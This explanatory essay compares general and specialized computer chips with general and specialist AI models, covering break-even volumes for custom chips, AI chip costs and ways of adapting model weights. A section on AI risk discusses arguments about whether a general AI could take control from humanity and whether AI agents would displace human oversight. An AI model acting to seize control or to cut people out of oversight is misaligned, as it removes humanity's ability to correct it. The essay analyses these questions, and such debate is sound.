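# Where the comparison with computer chips fails for general and specialized AI

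## The argument from chips to AI and what it assumes

Computer chips range from general-purpose processors, which can run any program, to specialized chips, which do one task or a narrow family of tasks faster or with less energy. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a similar range, from models that write, translate and program to models that only predict protein shapes. The chip industry has moved in both directions. From the 1970s on, makers of games and appliances replaced single-purpose circuits with programmable chips. More recently, companies that repeat one calculation on a vast scale, such as Bitcoin miners, have gone back to single-purpose chips. Writers on AI use this history to predict whether general or specialized systems will prevail, but they reach opposite conclusions, largely because they cite different periods.

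### What a factory fixes and what a model learns

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor in a laptop or phone. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. The same CPU can do a different task by running a different program. This flexibility uses extra energy, because fetching instructions, decoding them and moving data can take more energy than the arithmetic itself.

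A graphics processing unit (GPU) gives up some flexibility for speed. It has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, but it turned out to suit AI, where most of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Programmers can still write new programs for it.

The narrowest kind of specialized chip is the application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), whose task is built into its wiring. A Bitcoin-mining ASIC computes one mathematical function over and over. It fetches no instructions, so nearly all of its energy goes into the calculation, but it can't be used for anything else.

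The difference between these chips is fixed during manufacturing. Designers turn a circuit into a set of masks, which are patterned plates. The factory shines light through them onto a silicon wafer as it builds up the transistors (tiny switches) and the wires between them, layer by layer. Nobody can move the wires afterward, but owners can still change the programs and data in memory. Although that is enough to turn a CPU from a calculator into a word processor, it achieves very little on an ASIC, where a new task usually requires new masks and a new production run.

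AI models work differently. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. The weights determine what the network does, and nobody writes them by hand. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on many examples, measures how far the output falls short of an objective, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. The objective might be to predict the next word or win a game. Inference is using the trained network, for example to answer a question, and it ordinarily doesn't change the weights.

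A model has far more text to learn from in training than it would on the job. *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, illustrates this with a worker who reads ten pages a day, or roughly 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year. They expected future models to train on about a trillion tokens, which would take the worker half a million years to read. (They write 5 million, apparently a slip.) They infer that training will determine many of a model's fundamental abilities, even though developers can keep adjusting the model afterwards.

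A generalist model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, is meant to handle many kinds of task. A specialist model is trained or adapted for a single task or a narrow family of tasks. Most famous systems of the past were specialists. Willison (2026) quotes a passage that places AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, in a long line of single-purpose systems. According to the passage, language models had a purpose too, but the mechanism and scale of their training produced something much broader.

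The word "adapted" in that definition weakens the comparison, because developers often make a specialist by fine-tuning, which means taking a trained model (the base model) and training it further on a narrower set of examples. Nobody makes an ASIC from a finished CPU. Models and chips also sit at different levels, since a model is software that has to run on some chip, and a generalist model can run on specialized hardware.

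### From programmable chips to general AI

Liron Shapira's *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* makes the best-developed case for reading chip history as a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. Shapira starts with the arcade game Breakout, which ran in 1976 on a circuit board that did nothing but play Breakout. A game is a set of rules for processing information, and a single kind of machine can follow any such rules, though an observer at the time could have concluded that every game would always have its own circuit. A machine is called Turing-complete, after Alan Turing, if it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. By the 1980s the games industry was visibly moving to Turing-complete chips, and word processors, spreadsheets and kitchen appliances also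 came to use them. In Shapira's example, a microwave oven today contains a chip that can run any program, plus a program that makes it a microwave oven. An electric toothbrush and the computer that guided the Apollo moon landings share this two-level design.

Shapira then defines a parallel property. A goal-complete AI takes any goal as input and acts to steer the future effectively toward it. Just as a universal computer can imitate any special circuit, a goal-complete AI could pursue whatever goal any narrower AI pursues. Shapira argues that tools before computers were clumsy ways to process information, and that tools before AGI are "still just clumsy ways to steer the future toward desirable outcomes". Shapira therefore expects AI to converge on goal-completeness as electronics converged on the programmable chip, and considers that endpoint dangerous. Shapira treats the limits of present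 systems as poor evidence against this convergence, much as the limits of Breakout were poor evidence about the games that followed.

Some objections concern the definition. A commenter pointed to the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible function they might optimize. A superintelligence would therefore do no better than random action when averaged over every conceivable goal, most of which are as arbitrary as putting every atom in the universe in a particular position. Shapira answered that the same pedantry would undermine Turing-completeness, since most conceivable programs print near-random strings too long for any real computer to produce. The theorem isn't a practical worry, because nobody wants an AI for random goals, but the two concepts still differ. A machine either is Turing-complete or it isn't, and the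 proof covers every program, whereas goal-completeness depends on the word "effectively", which comes in degrees. Shapira concedes this about an AI that tries actions at random until one works, calling it a degenerate case.

A more damaging reply came from a computer engineer with experience of systems from microcontrollers (small, cheap processors with built-in memory, used in appliances) to AI accelerators. Turing-completeness, the engineer wrote, explains why a programmable chip can run a microwave oven, but not why manufacturers chose to use one. They did so because logic gates are cheap and extremely reliable, so all the unnecessary steps a processor takes add little expense or risk of error. If each gate had failed now and then, designers would have kept circuits short, as they did in analogue electronics.

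Current AI is not reliable in that way, so the engineer expected product designers to do as they always have and use the simplest controller that does the job. A Raspberry Pi, a complete small computer, costs $5 and runs Linux, yet the engineer's teams used a plain microcontroller wherever they could. The designer of one tankless water heater also added a thermal fuse in case the microcontroller left the heating element on. By the same logic, companies would reduce a general AI to a narrow one before letting it control a bus.

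Shapira replied that a microcontroller gets its reliability from the same electronic parts as a single-purpose circuit, and that software often makes a product more dependable because it is easier to get right than a complex circuit. The analogy would fail if a component found only in goal-complete AI proved unreliable, but Shapira saw no reason to expect that. The engineer disagreed, arguing that a system that carries a large store of its own intermediate thoughts from one moment to the next is very hard to debug because nobody can reconstruct the state in which it failed.

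The engineer makes the stronger case about why programmable chips spread, but the examples prove less than they seem to. A microcontroller is a Turing-complete chip, so choosing it over a Raspberry Pi means choosing the smallest adequate general machine, which is quite different from choosing an ASIC. The examples do support the claim that people buy the ability to do everything only when it costs almost nothing extra. Shapira partly concedes this later in the thread, agreeing that people will sometimes save money with a narrower AI, just as they use ASICs to mine Bitcoin.

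### The argument for specialists

Bitcoin mining is where the opposite use of chip history begins. A specialized chip beats a general one at the specialized chip's own task, often by a wide margin, so specialist AI should beat generalist AI. People seldom spell out the steps between those two clauses. Written out, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. Breadth costs performance. A system that can do many things does each of them worse, or at a higher price, than a system designed for that thing alone.
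2. A specialist stays as its makers left it. If the task changes, they have to make another.
3. Making a specialist takes a large fixed cost, money spent before the first unit sells, and only a high volume of use repays it.
4. Cost per unit of performance settles which system buyers choose.
5. AI resembles chips in all these respects.

If all five hold, specialist AI will displace generalist AI wherever enough people need the same task done.

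For chips, the premise that breadth reduces performance is close to an engineering fact. Every transistor that fetches and decodes instructions takes up space and power that an ASIC can use for its task. It is much less clear whether anything similar holds for neural networks. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* gives chess as an example. Early versions of ChatGPT made illegal moves, while anyone who passed the position to Stockfish, a dedicated chess program, and relayed its answer could beat every human player. The example is old, and it doesn't show that breadth caused the bad chess, because OpenAI hadn't built ChatGPT to play the game.

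*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues instead that it makes little economic sense to train many separate AIs, and that a developer should spend as much computation as possible, on as much data as possible, on one model. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that general methods which exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge, also seems to favour breadth. The disagreement depends on transfer, the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. Running games does not make a CPU better at spreadsheets, but if training a model on law improves its performance in medicine, breadth can be an advantage in itself.

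The next two premises, on permanence and fixed cost, explain why general-purpose chips still exist. If an ASIC's owner could rewire it overnight for a few dollars, there would be very little need for CPUs. So if specialist models turn out to be cheap to make and easy to revise, specialists should do better in AI than they ever did in chips, provided that breadth really does reduce performance. If it doesn't, cheap specialists may offer no advantage. Showing that AI models are easier to change than chips therefore reveals a real flaw in the comparison, but doesn't establish whether that flaw favors general or specialized models.

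The premise about cost per unit of performance fits a Bitcoin miner, whose electricity bill determines whether they make a profit, but it fits other buyers less well. Someone who doesn't know what tasks will come up tomorrow can't buy a specialized system for each one, and a laboratory seeking the best answer to a hard problem may care little about the price.

Both descriptions of the chip market are true, but they concern different parts of it. Shapira's examples are kinds of product, a great many of which need little computing. An electric toothbrush computes so little that a general-purpose chip wastes almost nothing, and the manufacturer saves the cost of designing a circuit. The believer in specialists has in mind a few tasks of enormous volume. A cryptocurrency mining company, for example, does nothing but compute, so the waste from a general-purpose chip would be most of its bill.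 We therefore cannot tell from chip history alone which of these cases AI will resemble.

### What hangs on it for AI risk

Some people think a world of narrow AI systems would be safer than a world with one general system in it. The engineer K. Eric Drexler pictured the narrow systems as a collection of superintelligent services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) of Drexler's work describes services that each turn inputs into outputs within one domain and do not improve themselves. Drexler accepted that someone would probably build a self-improving general agent eventually, but he expected that people would by then have the services to help defend themselves against it.

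Barak and Edelman reach a similar hope by dividing AI differently. They separate systems with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing software to a specification, from systems that plan over years and across many people and organizations. People can judge the first kind of work when it is finished, but they can't judge a company's ten-year strategy until someone has carried it out. They argue that an AI could take control from humanity only if powerful AIs with long-term goals existed and were the only powerful AIs in several key domains, because its opponents would be people equipped with every short-term AI then available. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other staffed entirely by AI, and judge that the second would have no decisive advantage.

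Their main reason is that skill at processing information helps less over longer horizons. A sophisticated weather model beats a crude one over a few days, but both forecasts approach the seasonal average further ahead, and Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in business and politics. They also cite Swedish army entrance exams, in which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if raw cognitive ability were the key to leadership, top executives should come from the top 0.1%.

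That inference is weak. As one commenter on Barak and Edelman pointed out, if success also takes charisma and luck, selection for those qualities will lower the average test score among successful people even when more intelligence always helps. Scores within the human range also tell us little about a system far outside it.

They also make an argument about training. Suppose a system receives a reward only at the end of a long sequence of actions, and each action has some probability *p* of leading to a dead end. The chance of completing *H* steps is then (1 − *p*)^*H*, which shrinks exponentially as *H* grows. With a 1 percent risk per step, about 37 percent of 100-step attempts succeed, but only about one in 23,000 attempts of 1,000 steps does. This is a real obstacle for a system that starts from nothing, but a smaller one for a developer who starts with a capable language model and can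 reward progress along the way, as AI companies have increasingly done since 2022.

Shapira takes the universality of computation as a reason to expect one general design to take over. Barak and Edelman draw nearly the opposite lesson from it. Once a machine passes the threshold of universality, they note, it is limited only by the resources of the whole system, not by the complexity of a single unit. They suggest that humans crossed a comparable threshold long ago and have since advanced by pooling knowledge, so a cleverer individual mind need not dominate a society that has good tools.

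The best-known reply to such hopes predates their essay and was aimed at a different proposal, Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI". Modeled on Google Maps, a tool AI would work out the best action and display it, leaving a person to act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents, meaning AIs that take the actions themselves, will outcompete such tools. An agent can do whatever a tool does by not acting, and it can do more when action helps. It can decide which data to learn from and how long to compute, and it can draw on outside software and databases. An agent can therefore use any tool that people can, perhaps better than they do.

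Keeping people in the loop also slows a system down. If human approval takes half the time of each decision in an automated trading system, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed. Gwern's other example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and the program caught their blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human errors, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people have since contributed little beyond preparing openings. Barak and Edelman mention the same decline in a footnote. But chess suits Gwern's case unusually well because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Barak and Edelman's main point is that running a company has neither.

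This affects Barak and Edelman's position less than it might appear. Their short-term AIs can drive cars and execute trades, so they are not tools in Karnofsky's sense, and they already allow the long-term AI to have short-term components of its own. The two sides still disagree about whether an AI planner would do much better than a human planner with the same short-term AIs. Gwern expects the human to become the slow and fallible part, while Barak and Edelman expect the chaos of the world to limit any planner. Demand, at least, has developed as Gwern expected. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reports that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it.

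These arguments are not quite about the same thing as the chip comparison, because a short-term AI need not be a specialist. A language model that answers one question at a time has a short horizon but very broad abilities. Whether breadth makes a system worse or more expensive still matters to these arguments, though. If narrow systems are better and cheaper at most tasks, people can equip themselves without building a powerful generalist, and Drexler's defence becomes easier to imagine. If breadth adds no cost, or brings benefits that make up for it, the best equipment and the most worrying system may be the same model.

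Gwern's claim that an agent can always match a tool also leaves out efficiency. A CPU can compute anything a mining ASIC can, but so much less efficiently that no one mines Bitcoin with one. Gwern acknowledges that agents can need much more computation to train, but expects their advantage to grow as hardware improves and tasks get harder. A generalist can also avoid much of the inefficiency of being general by handing work to specialists. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, which argues for specialization, describes Biomni, a system from a Stanford group in which a general language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Similarly, the CPU in an ordinary laptop runs the program and sends the graphics to a GPU.

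## How volume and fabrication costs decide between general and specialized chips

The buyer of a specialized chip gets more speed but has to cover the whole cost of designing it, whereas a CPU buyer shares the design cost with millions of other customers. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018; revised in *Communications of the ACM*, 2021) turns this trade-off into a formula. Which chip is the better choice depends on the speed-up, the number of chips and how quickly CPUs improve. The formula accounts for much of the chip history that people cite about AI, although some of its assumptions are strange.

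### Where the extra speed comes from

CPU designers don't know what programs the chip will run, so they have to compromise. Space on a chip is expensive. They can use it for more arithmetic units, which help if a calculation splits into many independent pieces, or for cache, a small fast memory beside those units, which helps if a program often needs data unexpectedly. CPUs get a lot of cache and fairly few arithmetic units. Designers who know the calculation in advance can divide the space differently. Thompson and Spanuth list four properties of a calculation that make this worthwhile: parallelism, regularity, locality and low precision.

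Parallelism matters a lot for AI. In one comparison, an Intel Xeon CPU handles 28 calculations at once, and an Nvidia P100 GPU handles 3,584. The GPU's clock runs at about a third of the speed, but the GPU still does far more work if the task has enough independent pieces to fill it. Regularity means that the same operations arrive in a predictable order. The P100 can move almost ten times as much data per second as the Xeon, but it waits at least six times as many clock cycles for any single item, even from its nearest memory. It can hide that delay only if the order is predictable enough for it to request data early. Locality means that the calculation rarely needs data from distant memory, and low precision means that it can use short, rounded numbers, which need less circuitry.

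Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom to run language models, exploits locality and low precision. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), it has 64 processing cores, each with its own slice of memory, so data travels a short and predictable distance. It does up to 3.4 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and up to 13.4 quadrillion on 4-bit numbers, roughly four times as many. This lower precision is good enough for inference, though perhaps not for training.

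Some calculations have none of these properties. Suppose a bank account holds $125 and two withdrawals of $100 arrive together. A chip that checked them in parallel would approve both. One expert told Thompson and Spanuth that nobody makes a widely used specialized chip for databases that handle such transactions, even though banks and card companies could easily pay for one.

The size of the gain also depends on who measures it. Nvidia listed speed-ups from moving programs to its GPUs that ranged from 5-fold for a plasma simulation to more than 35-fold for an image-recognition network. Researchers at Intel, which sells CPUs, had argued in 2010 that such comparisons often used poorly optimized CPU software. After optimizing the CPU software, they still found the GPU 2.5 times as fast.

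### The break-even volume

A factory can make copies of a finished design fairly cheaply, but a company first has to pay for designing and testing the circuit and for the masks. In 2018 these upfront costs came to about $80 million for a chip on the newest manufacturing process and about $30 million on an older one. At the lower figure, they add $30,000 to the cost of each chip if the company orders 1,000, and $30 if it orders a million. The break-even volume is the number of chips at which the specialized design becomes the better buy.

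Thompson and Spanuth imagine two buyers who spend the same amount. One buys a single specialized chip and uses it for *T* years. The other buys a CPU and replaces it with a newer one every *m* years until the money runs out, which also takes *T* years. The buyer who gets more computing done in that time made the better choice.

Let *P*ₛ be the performance of the specialized chip and *P*ᵤ the performance of the CPU on sale at the start. The specialized chip never gets faster, so it delivers *P*ₛ*T* in total. CPUs improve by a fraction *λ* each year, where *λ* = 0.48 means 48 percent. After *t* years they are (1 + *λ*)^*t* times as fast, which is the same as e^(*rt*) with *r* = ln(1 + *λ*). Adding up their performance over *T* years gives *P*ᵤ(e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*. The specialized chip therefore wins when

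*P*ₛ/*P*ᵤ ≥ (e^(*rT*) − 1)/(*rT*)

The left side is the speed-up from specialization. The right side is the CPUs' average performance over the whole period, as a multiple of their starting performance.

To find *T*, let *κ* be the cost of manufacturing one chip, which they take to be the same for both kinds. Let *F* be the fixed cost of the specialized design and *N* the number of specialized chips made. Each specialized chip then costs *κ* + *F*/*N*. Each CPU costs 2*κ*, because Intel's fixed costs were about as large as its manufacturing costs. If sellers add the same percentage markup to both, the price of one specialized chip buys (*κ* + *F*/*N*)/(2*κ*) CPUs, and each of those lasts *m* years. So

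*T* = (*m*/2)(1 + *F*/(*κN*))

They set *F* at $30 million, the figure for an older process, and *m* at four years. They set *κ* at $50 because Intel spent about $20 billion making the roughly 400 million processors it sold in 2015. They take the improvement rate from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics price index, which showed performance per dollar rising 48 percent a year between 2000 and 2004.

For a company of that period that needs 83,000 chips, the design cost comes to $361 a chip, so each specialized chip costs $411, against $100 for a CPU. The same money would buy about four CPUs in succession, which gives a *T* of about 16.5 years. By the end of that time, CPUs would be more than 600 times as fast as at the start. Their average speed over the period would be nearly 100 times the starting speed, so the specialized chip needs a speed-up of about 100 to match them.

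Between 2008 and 2013 the same index showed improvement of only 8 percent a year. The table gives the break-even volumes that Thompson and Spanuth report for both rates, with the value of *T* that each implies.

| Speed-up | Break-even volume, CPUs improving 48% a year | *T* | Break-even volume, CPUs improving 8% a year | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 chips | 16.5 years | 15,000 chips | 82 years |
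| 10-fold | 167,000 chips | 9 years | 27,000 chips | 46 years |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 chips | 3 years | 81,000 chips | 17 years |

In the early 2000s, a specialized chip ordered in a quantity of about 83,000 had to be 100 times faster than a general one to justify its cost. A few years later, it had to be only twice as fast. A new chip can double the speed of a great many calculations but can speed up very few of them 100-fold.

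These figures cover only hardware. Most existing software won't run on a specialized chip and has to be rewritten, which Thompson and Spanuth estimate costs $11 a line. They assume a programmer who writes five lines an hour and costs an employer about $55 an hour. Rewriting a program of 100,000 lines adds roughly $1 million to the fixed cost, which is little compared with $30 million. Rewriting Microsoft Office, at 45 million lines, would add about $500 million. That would raise the break-even volume for a tenfold speed-up, at the slower rate of CPU progress, from 27,000 chips to nearly half a million. AI coding tools must have lowered the cost per line since that estimate. Where rewriting is still expensive, it also discourages companies that have switched to specialized chips from returning to CPUs, because they would have to pay for it again.

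### The cycle that favored CPUs, and its reversal

For decades CPUs improved quickly because so many people bought them. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip. Intel instead built a programmable processor, the 4004, which it released in 1971. Since nearly any industry could use such a chip, each wave of buyers paid for the improvements that attracted the next. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories between 2008 and 2017. Anyone who designed a specialized chip had to compete with that level of investment and, soon afterward, with the next CPU.

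Thompson and Spanuth use electric motors to show that being general was not enough to start such a cycle. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. Hamilton Beach sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive several hand-operated appliances. Had motors improved as fast as processors later did, one cheap design might have powered everything in the kitchen. But powerful motors stayed expensive, so manufacturers built a different motor for each appliance. A modern blender's motor is about 350 times as powerful as the one in a handheld fan.

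Something similar began to happen to CPUs around 2005. Until then, engineers could make transistors smaller and run them faster without the chip getting hotter. After that stopped working, each new CPU improved less on the last, and owners who had replaced their PCs every four years waited five or six. The cost of a leading-edge factory was rising by about 11 percent a year, to around $7 billion, while the market grew by 5 percent. The number of companies with such factories fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by the middle of the next decade, and one of them soon gave up on the next generation. Thompson and Spanuth argue that the old cycle now runs backward. When users leave for specialized chips, CPU makers lose revenue, so CPUs improve even more slowly and the remaining users have more reason to leave. They expected computing to divide into a fast lane, for deep learning and other large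 applications, and a slow lane, for people such as climate modelers, whose calculations might benefit from a special chip but who are too few to pay for one.

This account of the reversal depends partly on a claim that is now out of date. In 2018 specialized chips often used older, cheaper manufacturing processes, so a customer who switched to one stopped helping to pay for the newest factories. The big AI chips use newer, more expensive ones. OpenAI's chip uses a 3-nanometer process (the number labels a generation and is no longer a measurement), as TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) cites supply-chain sources who expected the big cloud companies to move to the 2-nanometer generation by 2027 despite its price. One factory for that generation costs about $28 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer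 fab will come with a $28 billion tag*, four times the figure in the 2018 paper. Buyers of AI chips are helping to pay for such factories, and CPU makers can use the same processes. CPUs may still improve slowly because heat limits them, but specialized chips are not depriving them of new manufacturing technology in the way the paper describes.

### How long anyone keeps a chip

The last column of the table is hard to believe. At 15,000 chips, a specialized chip costs about 20 times as much as a CPU, so the formula compares it with 20 CPUs used one after another over 82 years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years.

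A real buyer would be more likely to spend the money at once and run 20 CPUs side by side. The job must then be split into pieces, but a job that gains a hundredfold from a specialized chip usually can be. If all the chips last four years, the specialized chip is the better buy whenever its speed-up is larger than the ratio of its price to a CPU's, regardless of how fast CPUs improve. With the same costs as before, the break-even volume is about 3,000 chips for a 100-fold speed-up, 32,000 for a tenfold one and 200,000 for a twofold one.

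The rate of CPU progress also matters because designing a chip takes time. Google needed 15 months to develop its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an ASIC for neural networks. At 48 percent a year, CPUs get 1.6 times as fast in 15 months, which would erase most of a twofold advantage before the first chip arrived. At 8 percent, they get only 1.1 times as fast. A company may also keep using the same design for several years while CPUs catch up. Slower CPU progress therefore favors specialization, but for chips with a large speed-up it probably matters much less than the fall from 83,000 to 15,000 suggests.

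The 8 percent figure is also uncertain because, as Thompson and Spanuth acknowledge, economists disagree about how to measure quality-adjusted chip prices. CPUs improved by 52 percent a year up to 2005 and by 22 percent a year afterward on SPECint, a standard speed test. With 22 percent in the original formula, a tenfold speed-up breaks even at about 74,000 chips. That is nearly three times the 27,000 in the table, but less than half of the 167,000 needed when CPUs improved by 48 percent a year.

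Buyers don't always have to choose between general and specialized chips. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* points out that manufacturers can put both kinds of circuit on the same chip, as Nvidia did when it added deep learning units to its GPUs. Thompson and Spanuth themselves note that general-purpose processors take up less than a fifth of the area of an iPhone chip. The rest goes to circuits for tasks such as graphics, motion sensing and neural networks. Because the phone already sells in huge numbers, such a circuit doesn't need a break-even volume of its own in the same sense, and only has to be useful enough to justify the space it takes up.

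### What a design costs now

Design costs have risen a great deal since 2018, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much. The usual figures come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), which estimates that a fairly large 2-nanometer chip costs $725 million to design. About $314 million of that is software and $154 million is verification, which means checking the design before manufacturing (Tom's Hardware, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). The total isn't directly comparable with the $30 million above, because Thompson and Spanuth count software separately, but the IBS estimate is still more than $400 million without software.

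IBS's numbers are probably high. In 2018 it estimated $542 million for a 5-nanometer chip, but Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* points out that if this were true, only two or three such chips would exist. By 2022 IBS's figure for the same generation was $416 million, which ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* describes as a maximum. The $725 million applies to a company that starts with no designs of its own to reuse, according to TechSpot. It is best read as an upper limit for an ordinary large chip, though estimates for the most complex GPUs reach about $1.5 billion.

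In the formula, *F* and *κ* appear only in the ratio *F*/(*κN*), so the break-even volume is proportional to the design cost divided by the cost of making each chip. A higher design cost therefore raises the break-even volume only if the cost of making each chip rises by a smaller proportion. For phones, the design cost has the larger effect. SemiMedia reports that IBS expected a 2-nanometer Apple chip to cost $85 to make. At that cost, and with a $725 million design, a twofold speed-up breaks even at about 1.2 million chips instead of 81,000, if CPUs improve by 8 percent a year.

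Nvidia's B200, a GPU used for AI, costs about $6,400 to make, according to the estimate in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. That is more than a hundred times Thompson and Spanuth's $50. With this higher cost and the $725 million in the formula, every break-even volume falls to about a fifth of its original value, and the volume for a twofold speed-up falls to about 15,000 chips. When each chip is this expensive, the design cost becomes a small part of the bill after fewer purchases.

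### The custom chips of the largest buyers

That calculation assumes that both kinds of chip carry the same markup, which is far from true for AI chips. The B200 sells for a reported $30,000 to $40,000, about five times what it costs to make. Broadcom, which handles production of Google's seventh-generation TPU, spends roughly $5,000 on each one, and Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000. So the manufacturing costs are fairly close, as Thompson and Spanuth supposed, but the B200's price is roughly three times the TPU's.

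Amazon's Trainium2 chip does about two-thirds as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's older H100, but it costs Amazon around $4,000, while the H100 sells for more than $20,000. Amazon therefore gets at least three times as much arithmetic per dollar from a slower chip. Thompson and Spanuth's formula doesn't allow for this, because it always requires the specialized chip to be faster. By early 2026 Amazon had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, so even a design cost of $725 million would add only about $520 to each.

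Much of that saving has nothing to do with specialization. Amazon and Google save money by avoiding Nvidia's margin, and they might save much of the same money by making a fairly ordinary GPU. If Nvidia cut its prices, part of the case for custom chips would disappear. The margin isn't all profit, though, because Epoch AI's B200 estimate leaves out research and software, which a company that makes its own chip has to pay for itself. A narrower circuit can also save only so much. Epoch AI found that across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the logic circuits, the part that specialization changes most, made up only about 13 or 14 percent of spending on components by the end of 2025. Memory, which every chipmaker has to buy, made up 63 percent.

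OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, is better evidence for specialization itself. Its 8-bit arithmetic speed is only about a third of that of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, but OpenAI argues that running language models involves moving so much data that a chip designed around those movements can answer faster and use less energy. Shan, Xie, Nanos and three colleagues (2026) tested it in OpenAI's labs and judged it the industry leader, which they say is unusual for a company's first chip. OpenAI plans to install gigawatts of these chips. At 700 watts each, a gigawatt could power at most 1.4 million of them, and fewer after accounting for networking and cooling. Even with half that number, a $725 million design would cost only about $1,000 per chip.

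Designing chips may also be getting quicker. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement of Jalapeño that the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and that its own models had sped up parts of the work. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start from the hiring of the team. By that count, Jalapeño was no faster to design than Google's first TPU, though it is a far more complex chip. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* gives much of the credit to Broadcom's years of experience with other companies' custom chips. If AI does bring design costs down, break-even volumes will fall in proportion. Loukides (2022), in *The General Purpose Pendulum*, wondered whether chips might become like printed circuit boards, which a hobbyist can now design with free software and order online for a few tens of dollars. So far they haven't,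 and the companies with custom AI chips are still mostly the largest buyers, among them Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was starting a design effort too, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

Smaller users can share the cost if a cloud company pays for the design and rents out the chips, which Thompson and Spanuth expected to happen. Anthropic, a large company, has been the main user of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and also uses Google's TPUs. But even the companies that make custom chips still use more general ones. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip only does inference, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others to train its models.

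These chips are also less specialized than Bitcoin-mining chips. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to run any large language model, including future ones, and a language model uses the same few operations whether it is translating a letter or writing a program. The volume is high because people with thousands of different tasks need much the same calculation. A chip with one model built into it would have to recover its cost from that model's users alone.

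## Retraining a model after it is built, and models fixed in silicon

One company, Taalas of Toronto, has built a chip with an AI model fixed in its silicon. Nearly every other AI model is a file of numbers in rewritable memory, so its owner can change what it does long after training ends, sometimes in less than an hour. An ASIC's owner can't do this, which is where the comparison with chips fails most plainly. How much this difference matters depends on how well the cheap changes work and what they leave unchanged in the model.

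### What an owner can still change

Read-only memory (ROM) holds data permanently. IOActive's *Bits to Binary to Bootloader to Glitch* (2024) explains that its ones and zeros are physical structures in a single layer of the chip. Many devices start up by running code from ROM. Backslash Security's *Missing Ability to Patch ROM Code* warns that a security flaw found in that code after the devices have shipped cannot be fixed. The recommended precaution is to design the chip so that it can load a correction each time it starts.

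A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip with a grid of logic blocks, and its owner can change the connections between them after it is made. But the switches that allow this take up space and slow the signals, so an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) does the same job faster and with less energy.

A model's weights are easier to change than either. The owner can train the model further or copy a different file of weights into memory, and the same GPU does a different job a few minutes later. Customers who rent a model from a company such as OpenAI never hold the file, and can change only what the company lets them. The ways to specialize a model vary widely in price.

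### From a prompt to a new base model

The cheapest way to change a finished model's behavior is to write instructions. An insurer that wants a chatbot to handle claims can put its rules and a few worked examples into the prompt, the text the model receives with each question. The weights stay the same, and deleting the instructions restores the original behavior at once. This costs almost nothing up front, but the model has to process the instructions with every request. Two thousand tokens of instructions add up to 2 billion tokens over a million requests, although providers can store and reuse some of the processing. The prompt also has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once.

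Fine-tuning puts the examples into the weights instead. Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight in the model. An adapter is cheaper, and the usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which dates from 2021. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices, and each matrix *W* turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. LoRA leaves *W* as it is and adds a correction:

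*W*′ = *W* + *γBA*

*A* and *B* are two thin matrices, and *γ* is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. (People often omit *γ* and write *W*′ = *W* + *BA*.) If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. In an adapter of rank 16, *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so it condenses the input numbers into 16. *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and expands those 16 numbers back into 4,096. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many as *W*. However, the correction can respond to only 16 combinations of the inputs and can push the output in only 16 directions, whereas full fine-tuning could change *W* in any way.

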